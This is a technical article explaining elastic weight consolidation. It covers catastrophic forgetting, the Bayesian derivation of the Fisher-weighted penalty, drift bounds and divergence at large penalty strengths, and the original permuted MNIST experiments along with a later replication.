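# Elastic weight consolidation: the Fisher-weighted penalty against forgetting and its use in graph, forecasting and language models

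## Catastrophic forgetting and the idea of anchoring weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training a neural network on several tasks in sequence so that it retains the earlier ones. A task is a stage of training with its own data, such as a set of images, a video game or a year of traffic records. While the network learns a new task, EWC pulls each of its weights (the numbers adjusted in training) back towards the old value, more strongly if that weight mattered for earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at DeepMind in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, which appeared as a preprint in December 2016 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2017. EWC belongs to continual learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with data arriving in stages. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation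 of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, still ranks it among the field's most popular methods and notes that a large proportion of studies include it as a baseline.

### How a network learns, and how it forgets

A neural network's weights are its adjustable numbers. A network that classifies images of digits takes in a list of pixel values, combines them with the weights through layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. For a classifier, it is usually the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the examples. The loss on an image is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1.

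The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training means computing the gradient on a small batch of examples, moving each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating this many thousands of times.

This procedure uses only the current data, so the network can forget earlier tasks. Suppose a toy network has two weights and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In task A, the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 2. In task B, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 5. Training on A from zero weights brings them to (2, 0). Training on B then raises both weights equally, since both inputs are 1, and stops at (3.5, 1.5). The network now solves B, but its output on A has changed from 2 to 3.5. The weights (2, 3) would have solved both tasks, but task B's loss is zero at either setting, so training on B alone doesn't favor them.

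Researchers call a sharp loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and call the unprotected procedure sequential fine-tuning. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the phenomenon in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their best-known experiment. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, and then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds on the twos, the share of correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. People who learn a second list of word pairs after a first also forget some of the first, but gradually.

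Researchers expected new learning to damage old knowledge somewhat. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, but this proved wrong. French traces the problem to the network's use of one set of weights for everything it has learned. This sharing helps the network generalise, but it also means that a change made for one task affects all the others. He adds that test failures can overstate forgetting, because a network that fails every old question can sometimes relearn the old material very quickly, which means that it had kept part of the knowledge. Later work found other cases where no such knowledge remained.

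Larger networks still have this problem. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes it as a frequent result of fine-tuning large language models. In its experiments on a three-billion-parameter model, training on worked answers damaged old abilities more than reinforcement learning did, although the model learned the new task faster.

### Why not train on everything at once?

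Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network learns both A and B if examples of the two alternate during training. Forgetting is therefore not caused by a lack of capacity. In this approach, called joint training, the loss covers all the tasks, so the weights can only settle where the network does well on all of them, which is (2, 3) in the toy network.

Joint training needs the old data and the time to go through them again. Van de Ven and colleagues report that companies tend to retrain their networks from scratch on all data at regular intervals, despite the expense, because continuing the training often gives unsatisfactory results. In other settings, the old data are not available for retraining. *Continual Learning for Acoustic Event Classification* (2025) lists devices without the memory to store what they record, and systems whose data should not be kept permanently.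 *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2026) warns, for example, that stored motion-sensor readings from monitoring elderly people amount to a full record of their movements, which may conflict with privacy regulations. With language models, someone else often holds the data, and *A Deafening Silence* (2026) assumes that whoever adapts a model normally cannot access the original training text.

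*Retrofit* (2025), a paper on malware detection software, objects that EWC still depends on data from the previous task, because it has to compute which weights mattered. This is true, but the computation happens only once, when training on the old task ends and the data are still available. The data can then be deleted. The dependence is a real problem for someone who receives only a trained network, with no record of which weights mattered.

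### Three families of remedy

*A continual learning survey* (2019) sorts the remedies by how they store what belongs to the old tasks.

Replay methods keep some old examples, or train a second network to generate imitations of them, and mix these into the new training data. This approximates joint training, and it tends to work best where it is allowed. In *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition*, replay's final accuracy on one sensor dataset was about 12 percentage points higher than that of the paper's own method, which stores no old examples.

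Parameter isolation gives each task its own weights. If every task has a completely separate network, learning a new task cannot overwrite the weights for earlier ones, but the total number of weights grows with each task. In *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, McCaffary (2021) doubts how well one parameter-isolation design, which adds a new column of layers for every task, scales as tasks accumulate. These methods also often need to be told which task a question belongs to so that the right weights can be activated, as *Neural Networks Remember More* (2025) notes for language models.

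EWC is a regularisation method. Such methods keep a single network and add a penalty to the loss for changing it. EWC stores no old examples, only the old value and importance of each weight. Too strong a penalty prevents forgetting but also stops the network from learning new tasks. Every penalty therefore has to balance retention against learning, a trade-off known as the stability–plasticity dilemma.

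### What the network knows at test time

How severe forgetting appears depends heavily on what the network must predict afterwards. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three settings.

In task-incremental learning, the network always knows which task it faces, as a musician knows which instrument they are playing. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same but the inputs change, as when driving first in sunshine and then in snow, and the network isn't told of the change. In class-incremental learning, the list of possible answers grows. A network that first learned cats and dogs, and later cows and horses, must also tell a cat from a cow, although it never saw the two in the same stage of training.

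One data set can serve for all three. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and Split MNIST cuts it into five tasks of two digits each: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, trained the same small network on it 20 times in each setting, with these average accuracies over all five tasks:

| Setting | Question at test time | Sequential fine-tuning | Joint training |
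|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The pair is known: which of the two digits is it? | 87.19% | 99.66% |
| Domain-incremental | The pair is unknown: is it the first or second digit of its pair (even or odd)? | 59.21% | 98.42% |
| Class-incremental | The pair is unknown: which of the ten digits is it? | 19.90% | 97.94% |

Joint training scores nearly the same across the settings, while the accuracy of fine-tuning collapses. The 87% in the first row overstates how much fine-tuning retains, because guessing between two known digits already scores 50%, and each pair also had its own output units, which later training didn't change. The 19.90% is almost exactly one fifth, the score of a network that gets the last pair right and everything else wrong.

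EWC did well in the task-incremental setting, struggled in the domain-incremental one and failed completely in the class-incremental one. A plausible reason for the failure is that the penalty can preserve the network's ability to distinguish 0 from 1, but no stage of training taught it to distinguish 0 from 9, and holding weights in place cannot add that ability. A claim that EWC works therefore needs to specify the setting.

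### Springs of unequal stiffness

EWC builds on the fact that a task rarely determines the weights uniquely. In the toy network, task A requires $w_1 = 2$ and leaves $w_2$ free, so a line of settings solves it. Large networks have far more weights than most tasks need, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that this makes it likely that some solution to task B lies close to the solution already found for task A. EWC therefore looks for a task B solution near that one.

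"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" compares the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value. Making all the springs equally stiff helps little. In the toy network, equal springs of moderate strength stop the weights at (3, 1), on the same diagonal path as before, and the network now gets both tasks wrong, answering 3 instead of 2 on task A and 4 instead of 5 on task B. Task A depends on $w_1$ but not on $w_2$, so $w_1$ should get a stiff spring and $w_2$ none. Training on B then changes only $w_2$ and reaches (2, 3), which gives the correct answer on both tasks.

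As a formula, the loss that EWC minimises during training on task B is

$$L_{\text{EWC}}(w) = L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w^A_i)^2$$

Here $w$ is the set of all weights and $w_i$ is one of them. $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on the new task. The anchor $w^A_i$ is the value weight $i$ had at the end of task A, and the difference in the brackets is how far the weight has drifted from it. $F_i$ is the weight's importance, or the stiffness of its spring, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues estimate from squared gradients on task A. The penalty strength $\lambda$ scales the whole penalty, which sets how much the old task counts against the new one. The formula doesn't determine $\lambda$, so it is usually chosen by trying several values.

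Anchoring weights does not guarantee that a shared solution exists. *Spiking Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Steering Angle Regression* explains that when the sets of weight settings that work for two tasks do not overlap, the penalty can only lead to a compromise. If task B had required the answer 4 for task A's own input, no choice of penalty strengths would have satisfied both tasks.

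### Where the idea came from

Most early remedies tried to make the network use different internal units for different patterns. This reduced the interference but made the network generalise somewhat less well. French and Chater (2002), in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*, instead used a method close to EWC. After training on the old patterns, the network is at a minimum of the old loss, where the loss surface is roughly a quadratic bowl. This bowl can stand in for the old loss once the patterns are gone. To estimate its shape, French and Chater fed random inputs through the network and recorded how strongly its outputs responded to each weight. They then trained the network on the sum of the bowl and the new loss.

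In French and Chater's first test, which used two sets of four patterns chosen to clash as badly as possible, the method cut the average error on the old set from 0.80 to 0.38. In their second, the network learned the voting records of 20 members of the US Congress one after another. Relearning a record afterwards took an average of 16.9 passes, compared with 30.8 for ordinary training. Both networks were tiny, the larger with 32 hidden units, and the method as tested could not have scaled much further because it stores a number for every pair of weights. A network with a million weights would need a trillion numbers. They suggested keeping only one number per weight but did not test it. EWC keeps one number per weight, and it measures importance on the old task's real data instead of random noise.

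Kirkpatrick and colleagues present the method as borrowed from the brain. When a mouse learns a new skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow stronger, and the small spines that carry them visibly swell. The enlarged spines last for months while the animal learns other things, and when experimenters selectively erase them, the mouse loses the skill. *A neuro-inspired computational model of life-long learning and catastrophic interference* adds that two different movement tasks enlarge spines on separate branches of the same type of neuron. Neuroscientists call the stabilising of individual connections synaptic consolidation, which is where the method gets the word "consolidation". "Elastic" refers to the springs, as Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*.

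Replay also has a biological model. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the brain first stores memories in the hippocampus, which can then reinstate them, and that the slower-learning cortex learns them through this repetition.

The likeness between EWC and a mouse's synapses is loose, as van de Ven also says. The mouse experiments make it plausible that protecting a minority of connections can preserve a skill, but they give no rule for how strongly to anchor each weight in an artificial network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues turned to probability theory for that rule.

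## How the penalty is derived from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. Kirkpatrick and colleagues apply it to a network by asking how probable each setting of the weights is, given the training data. The prior is the probability of a setting before any data, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the labels in the data. Ordinary training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is equivalent to maximising the likelihood. Adding a prior that favours small weights gives weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly during training.

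### Splitting the evidence between two tasks

Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the data of the two tasks. After both, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w \mid D_A, D_B) = \frac{p(D_B \mid w)\; p(w \mid D_A)}{p(D_B \mid D_A)}$$

The posterior after task A serves as the prior for task B. The likelihood of $D_B$ doesn't mention $D_A$, because once the weights are fixed, the old data have no further effect on what the network predicts for the new. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

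$$-\log p(w \mid D_A, D_B) = -\log p(D_B \mid w) - \log p(w \mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss on task B, summed over its examples. The second contains everything task A contributes. The calculation is exact so far. Henning, Cervera and colleagues (2021) note in *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* that updating in stages gives the same posterior as a single update on all the data. A network that could carry out this update exactly would therefore not forget, even though it was trained on the tasks one after the other.

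The constant is $\log p(D_B \mid D_A)$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote $\log p(D_B)$ instead, a mistake that Huszár (2017) corrected in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*. Both data sets carry information about the same unknown weights, so seeing one changes what to expect from the other, even if they were collected independently. Similarly, tosses of a bent coin are independent given its bias, but when the bias is unknown, a run of heads makes further heads more likely. The correction doesn't affect training because the term doesn't contain $w$, so its gradient is zero and EWC never computes it. Aich (2021) repeats the mistake in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, a walk-through of the method.

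The rule also assumes the same model for both tasks. Henning and colleagues point out that class-incremental learning often breaks this condition, because researchers add output units as new classes arrive. Giving the network all its output units from the start restores the condition, but EWC still did poorly in their experiments, so the change in model can't fully explain its failure in that setting.

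### Replacing the old posterior with a Gaussian

Up to a constant, $-\log p(w \mid D_A)$ is the old loss plus a term for the prior. Evaluating it at new weights means running task A's data through the network again, which amounts to joint training. EWC needs a summary that it can keep after the data are gone, and no compact exact summary is known for a neural network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore use the Laplace approximation, following David MacKay's 1992 work on neural networks.

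The approximation starts from a Taylor expansion, which describes a smooth function near a point by its slope and curvature there. The point is the anchor $w^A$, where training on task A ended. With $\delta = w - w^A$ for the drift,

$$-\log p(w \mid D_A) \approx \text{constant} + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at the anchor and $H$ is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. Each diagonal entry gives the curvature along one weight, which is how quickly the slope for that weight changes as the weight moves. Each off-diagonal entry gives how much moving one weight changes the slope for another.

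If the anchor is a minimum, $g$ is zero. If any entry of $g$ were nonzero, a small step along that coordinate, opposite to the entry's sign, would lower the function. The first-order term therefore vanishes, leaving a quadratic with its lowest point at the anchor.

A distribution is Gaussian (a bell curve) exactly when its negative logarithm is a quadratic bowl. Keeping only the bowl therefore replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on $w^A$, with precision (inverse variance) $H$. Where the bowl is steep in the direction of a weight, the Gaussian is narrow, which means that task A's data determine that weight closely.

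Huszár adds that, under some regularity conditions, the Laplace approximation becomes exact as the amount of data goes to infinity. With finite data, it tends to give a Gaussian narrower than the true posterior, which makes the penalty too strong.

### The Fisher information and why it equals curvature

Computing the Hessian of a large network is expensive, so EWC replaces it with something cheaper. The first step is to separate the contribution of the data from that of the prior. If the prior is a Gaussian around zero with variance $\sigma^2$ for every weight, then

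$$H = \sum_{n=1}^{N_A} H_n + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} I$$

$N_A$ is the number of examples in task A, and $H_n$ is the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood on example $n$. The last term adds $1/\sigma^2$ to every diagonal entry.

EWC estimates the sum over examples with the Fisher information matrix:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y \mid x)} \left[ \nabla \log p_w(y \mid x)\; \nabla \log p_w(y \mid x)^\top \right]$$

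The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and EWC evaluates the expression at the anchor. To estimate it, one takes an input from task A, draws a label from the network's predicted probabilities, computes the gradient of that label's log-probability, takes the outer product of the gradient with itself, and averages over many inputs. The diagonal entry $F_i$ is the average squared derivative for weight $i$. Drawing the labels from the network's predictions rather than from the data set matters for the proof.

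The definition contains only first derivatives, yet the Fisher information equals the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, give a short proof, which is easiest to follow for a single weight. Write $p$ for the probability of label $y$ and primes for derivatives with respect to the weight. Since $(\log p)' = p'/p$, differentiating again gives

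$$-(\log p)'' = \left(\frac{p'}{p}\right)^2 - \frac{p''}{p}$$

Now average over labels drawn from the network's predictions, which means weighting each label by $p$. In the last term the $p$ cancels:

$$\sum_y p \cdot \frac{p''}{p} = \sum_y p'' = \Big(\sum_y p\Big)'' = (1)'' = 0$$

The probabilities of all labels add up to 1 whatever the weight is, so the second derivative of their sum is zero. It follows that when labels are drawn from $p$, the average curvature, $-(\log p)''$, equals the average squared gradient, $\left((\log p)'\right)^2$. The same argument works for every pair of weights. The equality would fail if the labels came from some other distribution, because the terms would no longer cancel.

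A two-class example confirms this. Suppose one weight is the network's score for "yes", and the logistic function turns it into a probability of 0.9. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.1 if the label is "yes" and −0.9 if it is "no". The average square is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The curvature, calculated directly, is also 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for either label.

The Fisher information also gives the springs needed in the toy network with two weights. If we treat the network's output as the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the Fisher information depends only on how the output responds to each weight. On task A's input (1, 0), the output changes by the same amount as $w_1$ and does not depend on $w_2$, so $F_1 = 1$ and $F_2 = 0$.

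### How close the Fisher is to the Hessian

The proof concerns labels drawn from the network, whereas $H$ uses the labels in the data. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, describes the two matrices as averages of the same second derivatives under different distributions. They agree if the distributions do. Henning and colleagues state the condition precisely: on task A's inputs, the network's predicted probabilities must match the true probabilities of the labels. The observed labels then behave like draws from the network, and

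$$H \approx N_A F + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} I$$

Huszár assumes instead that the network makes nearly perfect predictions on task A. This differs from matching the true label probabilities, which a network can do without being able to predict each noisy label. Kunstner and colleagues explain why a close fit helps. For squared error and the usual classification loss, they bound the gap between the Fisher and the Hessian by the network's remaining errors on the training data, so the gap is zero if the network fits the data perfectly. Training can reach a minimum while sizeable errors remain, so *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) goes too far in calling the Fisher an exact replacement for the Hessian at a strict local minimum of standard losses.

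Kirkpatrick and colleagues use the Fisher information partly because, as just discussed, it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum. It also needs only first derivatives, which ordinary training already computes, so it is practical to compute for large models.

Third, the Fisher information is never negative (as a matrix, it is positive semi-definite), because it is an average of squares. The Hessian can be negative away from a minimum, and training rarely stops exactly at one. Negative curvature would turn the penalty into a reward that grows as a weight moves further from its anchor.

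### From a matrix to one number per weight

The Fisher matrix still has an entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to compute for a large network. EWC keeps the diagonal and sets the other entries to zero, so the time needed to compute the importances grows only in proportion to the number of weights and the number of examples. This approximation treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others, so the penalty ignores how weights act in combination.

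With this last simplification, the negative log-posterior after both tasks becomes

$$-\log p(D_B \mid w) + \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left( N_A F_i + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \right) (w_i - w^A_i)^2 + \text{constant}$$

Two changes turn this into the EWC loss. EWC drops the prior's term $1/\sigma^2$, and it replaces $N_A$ with the penalty strength $\lambda$.

Dropping the prior removes a weak quadratic penalty that would otherwise hold every weight near its old value, including weights with an importance of zero. *Rethinking Quantum Continual Learning with Quantum Fisher Information* (2026) describes the prior's curvature as either neglected or absorbed into the penalty strength $\lambda$. Absorbing it can only be approximate, because the prior adds the same amount to each importance, while $\lambda$ multiplies the importances and so leaves any that are zero at zero.

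### What lambda stands for

The derivation determines the penalty strength $\lambda$. If the new loss is a sum over examples, $\lambda$ should equal the number of old examples, $N_A$. Most software averages the loss, which divides the whole objective by the number of new examples, $N_B$, so $\lambda$ should be $N_A / N_B$. With 6,000 old examples and 2,000 new ones, that is 3, and with tasks of equal size it is 1. Doubling $\lambda$ from this value has the same effect as counting every old example twice.

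In practice, researchers tune $\lambda$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues searched for a value for their Atari games and chose 400. There is no clear theoretical value to compare with this, because an agent that keeps playing generates its own data and has no fixed number of examples. Huszár presents the free $\lambda$ as a way to control an approximation whose quality depends on how much data each task has.

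The tuned value also compensates for importances that are too large or too small overall. Van de Ven found that the best $\lambda$ can shift by orders of magnitude depending on how the Fisher information is estimated, and he therefore warns against copying the value from another paper. Part of a tuned $\lambda$ of 1,000 may only be correcting importances that came out too small, so it does not show that the old task should count a thousand times more than the theory says.

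### A derivation without curvature

Many programs compute importance from the observed labels, which gives the empirical Fisher. The cancellation in the proof above then need not hold, so the link to curvature weakens. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) justifies the empirical Fisher instead by requiring that the loss on every old example stay the same.

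Let $g_n$ be the gradient of the loss on old example $n$ at the anchor. A small drift $\delta$ changes that loss by about $g_n^\top \delta$. Squaring the change and averaging over the old examples gives

$$\frac{1}{N_A} \sum_{n=1}^{N_A} (g_n^\top \delta)^2 = \delta^\top \left( \frac{1}{N_A} \sum_{n=1}^{N_A} g_n g_n^\top \right) \delta$$

For a negative log-likelihood loss, the matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher, and keeping only its diagonal gives the EWC penalty. This argument assumes only that the weights drift little enough for the first-order estimate to hold. It doesn't require a probability distribution over the weights, weights that start at a minimum of the loss, or a Fisher that matches the Hessian.

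This argument fits the common implementations better than the Bayesian account does, but it justifies less. Because the penalty squares the change in an old example's loss, it penalizes a fall as much as a rise. The argument also gives no theoretical value for $\lambda$, which only sets how strictly the constraint is enforced.

### The assumptions behind the Bayesian derivation

The Bayesian route to the penalty rests on four assumptions, each of which can fail separately:

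- Training on task A ended at a true minimum. If it stopped early, the discarded slope was not zero, and the penalty holds the weights at a point that task A itself would have moved away from.
- The old loss is close to a quadratic bowl over the whole distance that the weights drift. If it isn't, the network can forget much more than the penalty registers, or the penalty can block changes that would have done no harm.
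- The Fisher information is close to the Hessian of the old loss. If the network fits task A poorly, some springs are too stiff and others too loose, and a single $\lambda$ cannot correct both.
- Weights don't interact. If they do, the penalty charges for changes that cancel each other out and undercharges for changes that add up.

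## How the penalty limits drift, and what the first experiments showed

The form of EWC's penalty alone puts a definite limit on how far each weight can move, whether or not the four assumptions behind the Bayesian derivation hold. In early experiments, this preserved performance on the old task in some settings but not in others.

### The pull on each weight

The slope of the penalty with respect to weight $i$ is $\lambda F_i (w_i - w^A_i)$, the penalty strength times the importance times the drift. This slope is the strength of the spring's pull, so the pull grows in proportion to the drift.

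The penalty's pull is zero at the anchor. Kutalev and Lapina (2022) point out in *Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues* that EWC therefore does not restrict the first training step on a new task. Later steps usually bring the important weights back.

Training settles where the pull cancels the push from the new task:

$$\frac{\partial L_B}{\partial w_i} = -\lambda F_i\,(w_i - w^A_i)$$

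If the new loss pushes two weights equally, and one has a hundred times the importance of the other, it drifts a hundredth as far. A weight with zero importance has no penalty, so it moves until the new loss no longer changes with it, as in sequential fine-tuning.

### A limit on drift

Training on task B starts at the anchor, where the penalty is zero and the whole objective equals $L_B(w^A)$. Suppose that training ends at some weights $w$ where the objective is no higher than at the start:

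$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w^A_i)^2 \;\le\; L_B(w^A)$$

No term in the sum is negative, so each term on its own can be at most the fall in the new loss. For any weight with nonzero importance, this gives

$$(w_i - w^A_i)^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\,\big[L_B(w^A) - L_B(w)\big]}{\lambda F_i}$$

Suppose a ten-class network starts task B by guessing, with a loss of 2.3, and ends with a loss of 0.1. A weight with $\lambda F_i = 1{,}000$ can have drifted by at most 0.07, and one with $\lambda F_i = 10$ by at most 0.66.

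This bound holds for a loss of any shape. It would hold even if the importances were random numbers, so it can't by itself guarantee anything about the old task. Such a guarantee requires the quadratic approximation to be right. If the old loss rises by $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i (w_i - w^A_i)^2$, then the first inequality limits this rise to the fall in the new loss divided by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the old loss rises by at most as much as the new loss falls.

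### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights. The old solution is (0, 0), the importances are 4 and 0.01, and the old loss is exactly the quadratic that these importances describe. The new loss is half the squared distance to (1, 1), and $\lambda$ is 1. Minimizing the new loss plus the penalty gives $w_i = 1/(1 + F_i)$ for each weight. The table compares EWC to using no penalty and to using a uniform penalty that gives both weights the mean importance, 2.005.

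| Penalty | Final weights | Old loss | New loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2.005 | 0 | 2.005 |
| Uniform | (0.333, 0.333) | 0.222 | 0.445 | 0.667 |
| EWC | (0.2, 0.99) | 0.085 | 0.320 | 0.405 |

EWC does better than the uniform penalty on both tasks because it lets the unimportant weight move almost all the way to its new target. Tuning the uniform penalty doesn't close the gap. If we weaken it until its loss on the new task is also 0.320, its loss on the old task is 0.378, more than four times that of EWC.

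The drift bound is loose here. Given the 0.680 fall in the new loss, it allows the first weight to drift by up to 0.58 and the second by almost 12, but they drifted by 0.2 and 0.99.

The example also favours EWC, because the penalty equals the old loss and minimising the sum is therefore the same as joint training. If we add $5w_2^4$ to the old loss, the importances stay the same, since this term has no curvature at zero, and EWC ends at the same point. The old loss there is now 4.89, compared with 0.28 for the uniform penalty. Both results satisfy the drift bound, but EWC has let the second weight move into a region where the old loss rises steeply, which the curvature at the anchor did not indicate. Kutalev and Lapina list among the method's limitations that the old loss can be very different even at points close to a solution.

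### Why a large lambda can make training diverge

According to the bound, a larger $\lambda$ always means less drift. But the bound holds only if the objective is no higher at the end of training than at the start, and a large $\lambda$ can break this condition.

Let $\alpha$ be the step size, the number by which gradient descent multiplies the gradient to get each step. Let $h$ be the curvature of the new loss along weight $i$, and ignore the other weights. Each step then multiplies the weight's distance from its resting point by

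$$1 - \alpha\,(h + \lambda F_i)$$

If $\alpha(h + \lambda F_i)$ is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots the resting point at every step but still converges to it. Above 2, each step is longer than the last, and training diverges.

In the two-weight example, $h$ is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight halves its distance at every step when $\lambda = 1$. It diverges once $\lambda$ exceeds 4.75, and at $\lambda = 10$ its distance grows by a factor of 3.1 per step, or about 80,000 after ten steps. The second weight still converges at $\lambda = 10$, so the weight that most needs protection diverges first. A smaller step size prevents this but slows learning.

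Kutalev and Lapina (2021), in *Stabilizing Elastic Weight Consolidation method in practical ML tasks*, encountered this problem in convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, and in self-attention layers, which language models use to relate words to one another. A few weights in these layers had importances several orders of magnitude above the layer's average. Leaving out the curvature of the new loss, Kutalev and Lapina found that a weight overshoots its anchor when $F_i$ exceeds $1/(\alpha\lambda)$ and diverges when $F_i$ exceeds $2/(\alpha\lambda)$.

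Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit. If a few very important weights supply nearly all of that length, clipping leaves almost nothing of the new task's gradient, and training mostly returns those weights to their anchors. In their 2022 paper, Kutalev and Lapina recommend clipping the gradients of the new loss and of the penalty separately and then adding them.

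Their main remedy replaces each importance in the penalty with

$$\frac{F_i}{\alpha\lambda F_i + 1}$$

The stabilised version of EWC hardly changes small importances but keeps large ones below $1/(\alpha\lambda)$, so the penalty's part of a step can never move a weight past its anchor. The experiments compared this version with ordinary EWC over 20 runs per setting, after tuning $\lambda$ for each. On ten versions of MNIST with shuffled pixels, ordinary EWC averaged 95.05% and the stabilised version 95.10%. On four image tasks with a convolutional network, the averages were 58.46% and 58.72%. Neither difference is larger than the uncertainty.

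The remedy therefore guards against divergence but doesn't improve a run that already works. The tests were also fairly mild because they used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps, which can itself prevent some divergence. The best $\lambda$ for ordinary EWC was 41 in the first test and 675 in the second, another reason not to reuse one network's value for another.

### Permuted MNIST

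Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST. For each task, they drew one random rearrangement of the pixels and applied it to every image, keeping the ten labels the same. A fully connected network's architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours, so each scrambled version is just as hard to learn as the original but requires different weights.

In the first experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 400 units learned three such tasks in a row, with 20 passes through the data for each. Plain training lost accuracy on the first task as soon as the second began, and lost more with the third. A uniform penalty reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned each new task and kept the old ones, as the two-weight example suggests.

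The second experiment used a longer sequence and compared EWC with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Dropout had been the best-known partial remedy, but earlier studies had reported reasonable results on no more than two permutations. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings, with hidden layers of up to 2,000 units. They also used early stopping for the dropout network, ending a task and restoring the best earlier weights if the error over all the permutations seen so far rose for more than five steps. Dropout still failed to scale to more tasks, while EWC's error grew only modestly.

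They then asked whether EWC had divided the network among the tasks or reused the same weights. To measure this, they scaled each task's importances to add up to 1 and compared the two sets. With a diagonal Fisher matrix, their measure of overlap reduces to

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \sqrt{\hat F^{A}_i\,\hat F^{B}_i}$$

where $\hat F^A_i$ and $\hat F^B_i$ are the scaled importances of weight $i$ for the two tasks. The overlap is 0 if no weight matters to both tasks and 1 if the importances are in the same proportions.

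For this test they used a narrower network with six hidden layers. When two tasks differed only in an 8×8 square of pixels at the centre of the image, the overlap was high in every layer. When they scrambled a 26×26 square, nearly the whole image, the overlap was low in the early layers but remained high near the output. This makes sense because the scrambled pixels need new processing in the early layers, while the labels are the same.

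The low overlap in the early layers also helps explain why EWC did so well. The network uses largely different first-layer weights for two different scramblings, so it can learn the second without much disturbing the weights the first relies on. It may have less room to do this when the tasks have more similar inputs. Van de Ven and colleagues write in *Three types of incremental learning* that researchers now seldom use permuted MNIST because they consider it too artificial.

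### The EPFL replication

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), at EPFL in Lausanne, repeated the permuted MNIST experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. They used the same two layers of 400 units but added batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer, because they couldn't tell whether the original network had it.

In the initial search for settings, plain training and the uniform penalty each reached about 95% validation accuracy, and the best strength for the uniform penalty was about 0.01. For EWC, the best $\lambda$ in the search was 1,000, but the three-task experiments used 10,000 or 20,000. Training sometimes diverged when either penalty was very strong, as the step-size condition predicts.

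On three tasks, EWC preserved the first task best, though it sometimes did slightly worse on the later ones. On ten tasks, with ten passes per task, EWC did significantly better than plain training on the first permutation, but the two methods had similar averages across all ten, because plain training forgot rather little in this experiment.

EWC had a clearer advantage on rotated MNIST, where each task turned the digits by a further 10 degrees, from 0 to 90. It improved both performance on the first task and average performance across tasks. With three tasks at angles of 0, 10 and 20 degrees, the networks forgot about as little as they did with permutations, but they forgot more when the angles were further apart (0, 40 and 90 degrees).

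The replication also revealed a problem with the early stopping rule. Training on most tasks stopped after about two useful passes through the data, although the limit was 100. The rule was triggered because error on earlier tasks rose as the network forgot them, not because the network had overfitted. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had added early stopping to help dropout perform as well as possible. If the rule worked the same way in their experiment, it may have protected old tasks by cutting short training on new ones, which would make the dropout comparison harder to interpret.

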